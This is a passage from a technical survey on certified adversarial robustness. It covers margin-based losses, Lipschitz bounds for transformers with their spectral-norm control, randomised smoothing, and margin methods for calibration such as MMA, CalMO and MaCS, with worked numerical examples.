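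m = √2 · L · ε

For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the offset is 1.414 × 0.141, or about 0.20. After the subtraction, the true class still has the highest logit only if its original margin was above 0.20, which is the condition for a certificate at that ε. The loss therefore treats an image that is correctly classified but not certified as an error.

Tsuzuku and colleagues designed this method for networks whose Lipschitz constant L isn't fixed, and estimated L during training. Scaling up the logits then raises the offset in proportion, so it can't turn an uncertified image into a certified one. It has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so training can adjust the temperature by changing the scale of the logits. A network with L fixed at 1 can't rescale its logits this way, so someone has to choose the temperature.

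Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, therefore added an explicit temperature:

T · cross-entropy(softmax((z − m·e_y)/T), y)

where e_y is 1 for the true class y and 0 for the others. The factor T in front stops the gradient from growing as the temperature falls.

GloRo, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead adds an extra class meaning "not certified". Its logit is the highest logit among the classes other than the predicted one, plus √2 · L · ε. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one. The extra class has the highest logit whenever the margin is too small for a certificate, so the network's output also shows whether the prediction is certified.

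Suppose an image has logits (0.50, 0.35, −0.10) and the first class is correct. The margin of 0.15 guarantees a radius of 0.106, which is less than 36/255 (about 0.141), so the image is classified correctly but isn't certified at that radius. The offset lowers the correct class's logit by 0.20 to 0.30, which puts the second class in the lead. GloRo leaves the original logits unchanged and adds an extra class with a logit of 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, which then leads. The cross-entropy is 0.88 for the original logits, 1.00 with the offset and 1.24 with GloRo.

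The derivatives of the losses are more informative than their values because they determine what training changes. The table shows how fast each loss falls as the correct class's logit rises, and how fast it grows as each incorrect class's logit rises.

| Loss | True logit | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Offset 0.20, T = 1 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
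| Offset 0.20, T = 1/4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| GloRo, ε = 36/255 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

At T = 1 the offset barely changes the balance between the two rival classes. A considerable share of the gradient still goes to lowering the third logit, although the true class already leads it by 0.60, three times the required margin. Lowering the temperature shifts most of that share to the second class, the only one preventing a certificate. GloRo has the same effect because its extra class's logit rises and falls with the nearest rival's.

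### When the margin is already large enough

Subtracting one offset from the true class's logit has the same effect as adding it to the logit of every other class. EMMA, a 2023 loss that Hu and colleagues later used for LipNeXt, lets the offset differ between the other classes. According to Brau and colleagues, EMMA requires the large radius against the class that is a close competitor, rather than equally against every class. In the example, the close competitor is the second class.

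Training similarly wastes capacity on images whose margins are already large. If we count only the nearest rival, with an offset of 0.20 and T = 1, the loss falls at a rate of 0.51 per unit of margin for an image with a margin of 0.15, which has no certificate yet. The rate is still 0.35 for an image with a margin of 0.80, four times what it needs. BRONet's logit-annealing loss, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduces the reward for raising margins that are already well above the target, so training can use more of the network's capacity on the remaining images. Lowering the temperature has part of the same effect. At T = 1/4, the two rates are 0.55 and 0.08.

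The hinge loss, max(0, m − margin), takes the idea to its limit, since it stops changing once the margin reaches m. Béthune and colleagues used a variant called HKR, which multiplies the hinge loss by a weight α and subtracts the margin itself:

α · max(0, m − margin) − margin

The last term keeps rewarding larger margins, but a large α makes it much less important than reaching m. The random-label experiment compared HKR with cross-entropy on the same network. The accuracies are for training images, since nothing learned from random labels can carry over to new images.

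| Loss | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 1/256 | 99.9% | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| HKR, α = 256, m = 36/255 | 99.8% | 91% | 19% |

Both losses let the network memorise almost every label, but HKR certified more than twice as many images at the smaller budget. The 91% also shows that most of these images lie far enough apart for certificates at 36/255, even with random labels, so a shortage of available margin can't explain cross-entropy's low certified accuracy on those images. At such a low temperature, cross-entropy falls very little when an already positive margin grows, so many margins stay too small.

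### Choosing the training radius

Prach and Lampert measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with their smallest AOL network. The training radius in the table is the offset divided by √2, the budget at which an image whose margin just reached the offset would be certified.

| Training radius | Offset | Temperature | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.09 | 1/64 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
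| 1/4 | 0.35 | 1/16 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1/4 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 5.66 | 1 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 22.6 | 4 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

Increasing the training radius from 1/4 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 7 points and raises certified accuracy at 108/255 by almost 15 points. At 36/255, the two settings differ by only 0.4 points. This difference may be due to chance, because Prach and Lampert report another result for a training radius of 1 whose accuracies differ from those in the table by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

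At every budget in the table, the best training radius is between 1.8 and 4 times the budget. The tested settings are too far apart to give an exact rule. A larger radius probably helps because margins tend to be smaller on new images than on training images. Hu and colleagues similarly set the largest training radius for LipNeXt on ImageNet to 1.5 times the test budget, which corresponds to an offset of 0.30 for a budget of 36/255 and 2.12 for a budget of 1.

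The AOL experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the offset, because the offset divided by the temperature is 5.66 in every row. The softmax always receives z/T with 5.66 subtracted from the true class, so apart from the overall factor T, the five losses differ only in how much they magnify the network's logits. The experiment is in effect another test of temperature, and it agrees with the results of Béthune and colleagues, who used no offset. Separating the two effects would require runs that vary the offset at a fixed temperature.

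On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for a radius of 1 had 16 points lower clean accuracy than the same architecture trained for 36/255. The training radius is the only difference in settings that Hu and colleagues specify, so it probably accounts for most of the drop.

The loss also makes architectures harder to compare. On CIFAR-10, AOL had higher certified accuracy at 108/255 than LipNeXt but much lower clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert attribute AOL's low clean accuracy to training mainly for high robustness, and the table shows that a smaller training radius would have raised it by several points. The published difference between AOL and LipNeXt may therefore be partly due to their losses rather than their layers. Béthune and colleagues recommend training each architecture at several settings and comparing the whole curves of clean against certified accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST,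 larger networks improved the entire curve, whereas changing the temperature only moved a network along it.

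## Bounding the sensitivity of transformers

The Lipschitz-bounded networks described so far multiply their inputs by weights that stay fixed after training. Transformers, which underlie most language models and many image classifiers, use attention to combine information from different positions, and attention computes its mixing weights from the input. As a result, standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so the margin of an ordinary transformer does not guarantee any radius. This is also true of the gradient-penalised Swin-B, despite its good accuracy under attack.

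### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a vector that stands for a piece of text or a patch of an image. An attention layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v, each with d components. Its output at position i is

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼvⱼ, with weights Pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

The input therefore sets both the weights and the values that they multiply.

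Two tokens are enough to show the consequence. Let each token be a single number, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = s, and let all the learned weights be 1. The first token's two scores are both zero, so each token gets half the weight and the output at the first position is s/2. If x₁ moves slightly, the difference between the scores changes at rate s. The softmax turns this into a change in the second token's weight at rate s/4, and that weight multiplies the value s. Adding ½ for the first token's own value, the slope of the output is

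½ + s²/4

The slope is 1.5 for s = 2, 25.5 for s = 10 and 2,500.5 for s = 100, so no finite constant bounds it for every input. For s = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 5 to 7.32.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. When one token is zero, the slope of the attention output at that token contains the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't help. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax's output never changes by more than half the change in the scores, in any ℓp norm, so the softmax isn't the cause.

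Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts each token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This bounds the size of the tokens that enter attention, but the division has no Lipschitz constant either. For a token with two components, layer normalisation sends (0.001, −0.001) to (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) to (−1, 1), which magnifies the distance between them a thousandfold. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite but still very large.

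### Substitutes for standard attention

One remedy is to bound the inputs, because attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set, with a constant that depends on the set. Castin, Ablin and Peyré show in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that for sequences of n tokens from a bounded set, this constant is at most proportional to √n. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies a class of transformers built on this principle, in which each attention layer takes a small step whose permitted size depends on the range of its inputs. It proves that these transformers can approximate any function in a suitably Lipschitz-constrained space.

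Kim and colleagues instead replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d. In the two-token example, the weight of a distant token then shrinks much faster than its value grows, and the slope never exceeds about 1.3. The queries and keys must share one weight matrix for the slope to stay bounded. If the queries were 2x and the keys x, tokens at s and 3s would be equally far from the first token's query, 2s. Each would get half the weight however large s became, so the slope would again be unbounded.

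The sensitivity of distance-based attention is bounded for all inputs, but the bound grows with sequence length n, roughly as √n · log n in the Euclidean norm. For 200 tokens and one attention head with 64 components and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, the bound is about 24. Multiplying the bounds of twelve such layers gives more than 10¹⁶.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues designed *LipsFormer*, an image classifier, for stable training. They replaced the dot product with cosine similarity, and layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Cosine similarity divides by the tokens' lengths, so its bound depends on a small constant ε that keeps the divisor away from zero. At ε = 10⁻⁶, this multiplies the bound by 1,000. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the official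 code sets ε to zero, which may rule out any finite bound.

### How to bound a whole transformer

Newhouse and colleagues keep the dot product but divide it by d instead of √d, as Large and colleagues had proposed in 2024. They measure a token by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, which is its Euclidean length divided by √d, and a sequence by its largest token. If a query and a key both have RMS size 1, their dot product can be as large as d, so dividing by d keeps the score between −1 and 1. The attention operation then has a Lipschitz bound of

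max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

where each norm is the largest RMS size of any value, query or key. The bound is 1 for inputs of size at most 1, but 100 for inputs of size 10. Since the queries, keys and values all change with the same input, Newhouse and colleagues also divide the output by three.

The bound for the whole network follows in four steps:

1. Limit the vectors that represent the input tokens to RMS size 1.
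2. Work through the layers to find the largest size that activations can reach. An attention block can enlarge them by at most the product of the norms of its value and output matrices, and a feed-forward block by at most the product of its two matrices' norms.
3. Use these sizes and the weight norms to bound the Lipschitz constant of each block.
4. Combine the blocks through their skip connections.

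Because an ordinary skip connection adds the constants of its two branches, 24 blocks with constant 1 would give a bound of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues instead compute (1 − α)x + α · block(x), with α = 1/24 in their largest model. A bound of L before the connection becomes

(1 − α)L + α · L · L_block

after it, and stays at L if the block's constant is 1. They remove layer normalisation altogether.

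The printed formula for feed-forward blocks gives a bound that is slightly too low. The network already divides its activation function, GELU, by 1.1289 to limit its slope to 1, but the formula divides the product of the weight norms by 1.1289 again. If the code follows the formula, correcting the formula in both places would raise the bound for the most tightly constrained large model by roughly 6%.

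### Capping singular values

The bound is useful only if the weight norms stay small throughout training. These are rescaled spectral norms, which equal the ordinary spectral norm for square matrices. Newhouse and colleagues compared seven methods for controlling them, including two new ones.

*Spectral hammer* finds the largest singular value after each update and sets it to the chosen maximum, σ_max. With σ_max = 2, it turns diag(2.1, 2.05, 1) into diag(2, 2.05, 1). The spectral norm is still 2.05, because the method changes only one singular value per update.

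*Spectral soft cap* acts on every singular value at once, first replacing each σ by σ − ασ³ and then replacing the result y by y + αy³. Both steps are odd polynomials that can be applied directly to the matrix, without a singular value decomposition. The cubic terms change large singular values much more than small ones. With α = 0.0306, the same matrix becomes diag(2.00, 1.96, 0.997). Weight decay or spectral normalisation strong enough to reduce 2.1 to 2 would also shrink the last entry to 0.952.

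Choosing α requires a limit on how far one update can raise a singular value. AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, scales the step for each weight separately, so a 256-by-256 update can have every entry equal to η and therefore a spectral norm of 256η. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, makes the update matrix approximately orthogonal before multiplying it by the learning rate η. The update's spectral norm is then at most about η, so no singular value can rise by more than that. Newhouse and colleagues prove that, for any learning rate, some α keeps a matrix's spectral norm at or below σ_max throughout training, provided it starts there.

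Muon also turns ordinary weight decay into a strict limit. If each step multiplies the weights by 1 − λη and then adds an update of norm at most η, a weight norm w can't grow beyond the point where

w(1 − λη) + η = w

which gives w = 1/λ. A decay strength of 0.1 therefore limits the norm to 10. Spectral hammer suits Muon less well, because Muon's updates can raise many singular values together. In the experiments it failed to hold the norm at its target.

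### Results on images and text

The first comparison covered about 1,600 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers trained on Shakespeare's text. In both settings, networks trained with Muon reached lower validation losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than those trained with AdamW. Of the methods tested with Muon on CIFAR-10, only spectral normalisation, soft cap and a sharper version of soft cap called hard cap came within one percentage point of weight decay's accuracy.

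The Shakespeare transformers had about 2 million parameters and predicted one character at a time. One with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy and a loss of 1.29. A published baseline had a loss of 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may not have been well tuned. The lowest loss was 1.20, from a transformer with a bound of about 6.

The larger models had 145 million parameters and predicted the next token of internet text. In the table, accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly, and the last column gives the largest activation measured on a sample of text.

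| Model | σ_max | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | – | none | 0.7B | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | – | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7B | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7B | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7B | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7B | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
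| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7B | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8B | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

Matching the baseline required a sensitivity bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. However, the weight constraints kept training stable without layer normalisation or the baseline's other stabilising measures, whereas an unconstrained model with the same modified architecture diverged.

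### What these bounds mean for robustness

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful robustness guarantee. Even with a margin of 100, it would guarantee robustness only within a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶², far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

The bound also does not show that the model is fragile. With σ_max = 16, the worst case allows activations to grow to about 10²⁰ over the 24 skip connections, and the bound for attention grows with the square of their size. Its true sensitivity is unknown, but the model operates very far from the worst case, since the largest measured activation was 160.

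The bound of 10 is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to the RMS change across all the logits. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single logit can change by up to √50,000, or about 224, times the RMS change. To guarantee a prediction when every input vector may move by an RMS size of 0.01, the margin would have to be about 32. A strict certificate would also have to allow for numerical error, since Newhouse and colleagues used two rounds of power iteration, which left the weight norms around 10% above their targets, and ran the matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format.

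The test of robustness to attacks used two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks and no transformers. One network was trained using Muon with soft cap and had a sensitivity bound of 15.2, while the other was trained using AdamW with weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. Both had about 45% clean accuracy. Under ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the Muon network kept higher accuracy as the attack budget grew, and its average confidence in the correct class started lower but fell more slowly. Because the networks also differ in optimiser, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

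These two bounds look large because they are measured on the RMS scale. An image has 3,072 components and the output has 10, so converting to ordinary Euclidean lengths multiplies both bounds by √(10/3,072), giving 0.87 and 435. The first network is therefore at least as tightly bounded, relative to the pixel values it receives, as the 1-Lipschitz networks described earlier. Its bound could have been used to compute certificates, but Newhouse and colleagues report no certified accuracy for it.

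### Transformers that do have certificates

Published certificates for vision transformers are much weaker than those for convolutional networks. In 2023, Gupta and Verma introduced *CertViT*, which starts from a pre-trained transformer with distance-based attention and alternates between lowering its Lipschitz bound and restoring its accuracy. At an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 36/255, Menon and colleagues compared CertViT's certified accuracy with that of the convolutional LiResNet and their own LipShiFT, which replaces attention with shifts.

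| Dataset | Network | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CertViT | 75.1% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipShiFT | 71.8% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipShiFT, with generated images | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet, with generated images | 82.1% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CertViT | 46.2% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipShiFT, with generated images | 44.5% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet, with generated images | 55.5% | 41.5% |
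| Tiny-ImageNet | CertViT | 36.3% | 2.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipShiFT | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet, with generated images | 46.7% | 33.6% |

CertViT, the only one of the three models with attention, has clean accuracy similar to LipShiFT's but far lower certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy is about 44% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 20% on CIFAR-100 and 6% on Tiny-ImageNet. LipShiFT does much better but still trails LiResNet, which has the same number of parameters.

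LipShiFT's figures may also be too high. At test time, Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by one minus the dropout rate. Standard software switches dropout off then without shrinking the activations, so this adjustment would enlarge the certified radii without making the network less sensitive.

For text, *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes the linear operations inside attention orthogonal and bounds the softmax's contribution separately. It reports better certificates than earlier methods for transformers on several language tasks. Such certification does not yet extend to ordinary language models. *BlockCert* (2025), which extracts simplified copies of transformer blocks, notes that nobody can currently prove all the blocks of a real model to be 1-Lipschitz over the full input space in a useful norm, so it relies partly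 on errors measured on sample prompts. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and considered Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, needs no Lipschitz bound on the original network. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most likely classes win the vote with probabilities p_A and p_B, the guaranteed radius is

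(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The formula holds for any classifier, including one with standard attention, but the noise can reduce accuracy, as it did when *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) smoothed the encoder of a pre-trained model.

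## Training for large margins and calibrated confidence together

A logit margin guarantees a radius only when the network's Lipschitz constant is known, and ordinary networks have no useful bound on theirs. Two recent methods still train ordinary networks for large margins, in the hope of also making their confidence more reliable. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika et al., 2026) presents CalMO, which tries to raise the margin at the worst input near each training image. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) presents MaCS, which sets a minimum margin at the image itself and rewards stable predictions under noise and blur. An older calibration method instead stops margins from growing too large.

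### Enlarging distances and limiting logits

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues trained networks for a large boundary distance, which they estimated with a first-order approximation. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, object that such local estimates are often inaccurate, and say that methods of this kind had not achieved strong robustness. Their own method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, locates the boundary with an attack. For each correctly classified training image, it takes three steps:

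1. Run PGD at a starting budget to find a promising direction.
2. Search along that direction for the point where the class changes.
3. If that point is closer than a chosen limit, lower the loss there.

Suppose the logit difference at distance t along the direction is 1 − 2t, so the boundary is at t = 0.5. Raising the difference by 0.1 without changing the slope moves the boundary to 0.55. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point increases the boundary distance if the training step is small enough. In practice, PGD may not find that point. The full method also trains on all the original images with ordinary cross-entropy.

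Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every image, even when the decision boundary is much closer to the image than that budget. Training can then reduce the loss at that budget while moving the boundary towards the image. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 37.8% of sampled training images had an ℓ2 boundary distance below 0.05 after standard adversarial training, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

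Ding and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers under ℓ∞ budgets with ten PGD runs from random starting points and attacks transferred from 31 other networks. They counted a classifier as failing on an image if any attack succeeded.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
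| PGD at 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| MMA, limit 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| MMA, limit 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

Standard training at 24/255 fell to chance accuracy, while MMA training still worked with a limit of 32/255. MMA is therefore useful when the right budget is unknown, although TRADES was more robust at 4/255 and 8/255. The attacks used in the evaluation were stronger than a single PGD run, but they predate AutoAttack, which might lower the figures.

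Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, limit margins to improve calibration. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the true class has probability 1, so training keeps pushing the logits apart and the network becomes overconfident. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the other classes, counteracts this by pulling all the logits together, however close they already are. Margin-based label smoothing pulls only when a logit trails the highest one by more than m:

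cross-entropy + λ · Σₖ max(0, maxⱼ zⱼ − zₖ − m)

With ten classes and m = 6, a network can reach a confidence of 97.8% before the penalty applies. On CIFAR-10, this setting lowered a ResNet-50's ECE from 5.85% to 1.16%, with 95.25% clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, m = 10 lowered ECE from 3.73% to 1.64% and clean accuracy from 65.0% to 64.7%. On a dataset of 200 bird species, a ResNet-101's ECE fell from 6.75% to 2.78% and its accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

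The choice of m matters more than Liu and colleagues suggest. On CIFAR-10, m = 20 gave an ECE of 3.05%, worse than the 2.79% from ordinary label smoothing, although they say that even a poorly chosen m beats existing calibration losses.

MMA training and margin-based label smoothing can be compatible, though they seem opposed, because they act on different quantities. MMA training increases the distance in input space from an example to the decision boundary, which Ding and colleagues call the margin. Margin-based label smoothing, from Liu and colleagues, limits the differences between logits. Rescaling the logits changes those differences but not the distance, so a network can have both distant boundaries and moderate logits.

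The conflict is more direct when a method raises the logit margin itself, but even then a minimum margin can coexist with a maximum. MaCS penalises margins below 1, and Liu and colleagues' method penalises logit gaps above 6 on CIFAR-10, so an image whose rival classes all trail by between 1 and 6 incurs neither penalty.

### A bound on calibration error

Morosini and colleagues justify larger margins with a bound on ECE. Let m be the true class's margin at an input, and let m_ε be its lowest margin at any input within a distance ε. With K classes, the proof runs as follows:

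1. ECE compares average accuracy with average confidence in each group of predictions. Averaging the individual gaps between correctness (1 or 0) and confidence gives at least as large a number, because positive and negative gaps no longer cancel.
2. If a prediction is right, its gap is 1 − p_y, where p_y is the true class's probability. If it is wrong, its gap is the probability of the wrong class, which is at most 1 − p_y.
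3. Let S be the sum of exp(zⱼ − z_y) over the wrong classes. Then 1 − p_y = S/(1 + S), which is at most S. Each of the K − 1 terms in S is at most exp(−m).
4. The worst nearby margin m_ε can't exceed m, so exp(−m) is at most exp(−m_ε).

Averaging over inputs gives

ECE ≤ (K − 1) · E[exp(−m_ε)]

The last step only loosens the bound that the ordinary margin m would give, so the inequality alone provides no reason to care about nearby inputs. Morosini and colleagues care about them because of how margins carry over from training images to new ones.

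For ten classes, a bound of 0.05 requires a margin of ln(180), or about 5.2, if every input has the same margin. The network must then classify every input correctly, with a confidence of at least 95.2%. An average margin of 5.2 isn't enough, because the exponential gives most weight to the lowest margins. If 99% of inputs have a margin of 10 and the rest have a margin of −1, the average is 9.9 but the bound is 0.245.

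A misclassified input has a margin of zero or less, so its exponential term in the bound is at least 1. The bound is therefore at least K − 1 times the error rate. For ten classes, it can fall below 0.05 only if the error rate is below 0.56%. Above an error rate of 11.1%, it exceeds 1, the maximum possible ECE. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that Morosini and colleagues compare in their main experiments misclassify between 14% and 25% of test images, so the bound doesn't restrict the test ECE of any of them.

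Using the worst nearby margin raises the bound further, because an input then counts as an error if any change within ε can alter its class. For the MMA network with 47.2% accuracy under attack at 8/255, the bound at that budget is at least 4.7.

Larger margins can also worsen calibration on new images. Suppose a ten-class network is right 90% of the time and its predicted class always leads every other class by the same amount a. The bound in the table uses ordinary margins.

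| Lead a | Confidence | ECE | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 25% | 65% | 5.4 |
| 4.4 | 90% | 0% | 73 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 9.96% | about 20,000 |

The network is perfectly calibrated at a lead of 4.4, but the bound is 73. The lead that minimises the bound would leave the network severely underconfident. Raising the lead to 10 makes the network more confident in its mistakes as well as its correct predictions. The limit in margin-based label smoothing prevents this. To reduce the bound to a useful level, training has to correct the mistakes, which rescaling the logits can't do.

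The theory is more informative on the training set once the network classifies every image correctly. ECE then equals the average of 1 − p_y, which lies between 1/K times and K − 1 times the average of exp(−m). Training ECE must therefore approach zero as the margins grow.

### Does calibration follow curvature?

Morosini and colleagues also connect margins with the curvature of the loss. They mean curvature with respect to the weights, whereas the input-gradient experiments discussed earlier measured it with respect to the input. Their measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that uses only the network's first derivatives. They prove that

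curvature ≤ 2C²(K − 1) · E[exp(−m_ε)]

where C is an upper limit on the spectral norm of the logits' Jacobian with respect to the weights. The exponential appears because cross-entropy becomes flat in the logits as one class's probability approaches 1.

ECE and curvature thus have upper bounds that share a factor, but they don't necessarily move together. The connection is tighter when the network classifies every training image correctly, in which case curvature for ten classes is at most 180C² times training ECE.

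To measure the connection, the researchers trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and tracked both quantities throughout training. The table gives the correlation between them, averaged over four learning rates. SGD updates the weights using small random batches, and SAM optimizes for weights where small changes barely raise the loss.

| Optimiser | Correlation, training ECE | Correlation, test ECE |
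|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With AdamW and Muon, the correlation on test data almost vanished. With Muon, training ECE fell close to zero but test ECE stayed high, which would happen if the model made some wrong test predictions with high confidence.

Even the strong correlations don't establish a cause. Curvature and training ECE both rose early in training and later fell, and two curves with that shape correlate whatever their causes. SAM kept curvature lower than ordinary gradient descent, but training ECE peaked at a similar level. BulkSGD, which removes the steepest directions from each update, had a lower peak in training ECE even though its curvature reached the thousands. Morosini and colleagues conclude that the path training takes matters more than the flatness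 of the final solution. The same results make it doubtful that reducing curvature alone would improve calibration.

### CalMO's objective

CalMO adds two terms to cross-entropy:

cross-entropy + λ_r · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x_adv)) + λ_s · ‖∇ₓm(x)‖²

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different.

- Cross-entropy raises the true class's margin at the original image.
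- The KL term, which comes from TRADES, penalises differences between the predictions on the original image and on an attacked copy, x_adv. A network that always gave the same output would satisfy it, so it needs cross-entropy beside it.
- The last term penalises the slope of the margin with respect to the input.

The extra terms are there because a large margin at an image can collapse nearby. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance throughout the neighbourhood, then

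m_ε ≥ m − εL

With m = 8, L = 100 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is −2, so the bound gives no guarantee despite the large margin. The ordinary ResNet-56 described earlier had this kind of margin.

Morosini and colleagues argue that these fragile margins explain poor calibration on new images, because a test image near a training image shares its good margin only if that margin holds between them. The argument is weak at their perturbation limit of 8/255, since a new photograph is unlikely to match a training photograph to within eight brightness levels at every pixel. Like the earlier penalties, the slope term acts only at the training image, not throughout the neighbourhood.

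The slope term avoids two of their weaknesses, because inflating the logits makes it larger and adding the same function to every logit leaves it unchanged. But a network can still reduce the term by shrinking the logits, as it can with the Jacobian penalty. Better calibration could therefore come partly from smaller logits, without any gain in robustness.

### Calibration with CalMO

The main experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with λ_r = 0.5 and λ_s = 0.01. The training attack took three PGD steps of 2/255 from the original image, so it could move at most 6/255, less than the nominal limit of 8/255. The table compares CalMO with cross-entropy, each added term alone, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. All figures are for test images.

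| Optimiser | Clean, cross-entropy | Clean, CalMO | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, slope term | ECE, KL term | ECE, CalMO | ECE, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.1% | 8.1% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.2% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.7% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| SAM | 85.0% | 85.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 8.9% |

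CalMO improved average accuracy and ECE with every optimiser, but its gains with SAM were smaller than the variation between runs. Muon was the only optimiser with which CalMO's two terms worked better together than either did alone. Focal loss had a clearly lower average ECE than CalMO with SGD, while the differences between them with AdamW and Muon were within the variation between runs. With SAM, focal loss made calibration much worse.

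The choice of optimiser mattered as much as the choice of loss. SAM with plain cross-entropy had an ECE of 2.0% and 85.0% accuracy, while Muon with CalMO had about the same ECE but lower accuracy.

Morosini and colleagues did not tune the penalty weights, so better settings might exist. But the cross-entropy baselines are weak. Training lasted 10,000 steps, about 28 passes through the data, and accuracy stayed far below the 95% that Liu and colleagues' larger ResNet-50 reached on the same dataset. Some of CalMO's gain may come from regularising a network that overfits, so a better training recipe could reduce it.

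*Too Sharp, Too Sure* uses PGD only in training and does not report accuracy under any attack. CalMO probably improves robustness, since it is similar to TRADES, but nobody has measured by how much.

### MaCS

MaCS replaces the attack with ordinary image changes. Its loss is

cross-entropy + 0.1 · max(0, 1 − m)² + 0.5 · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃))

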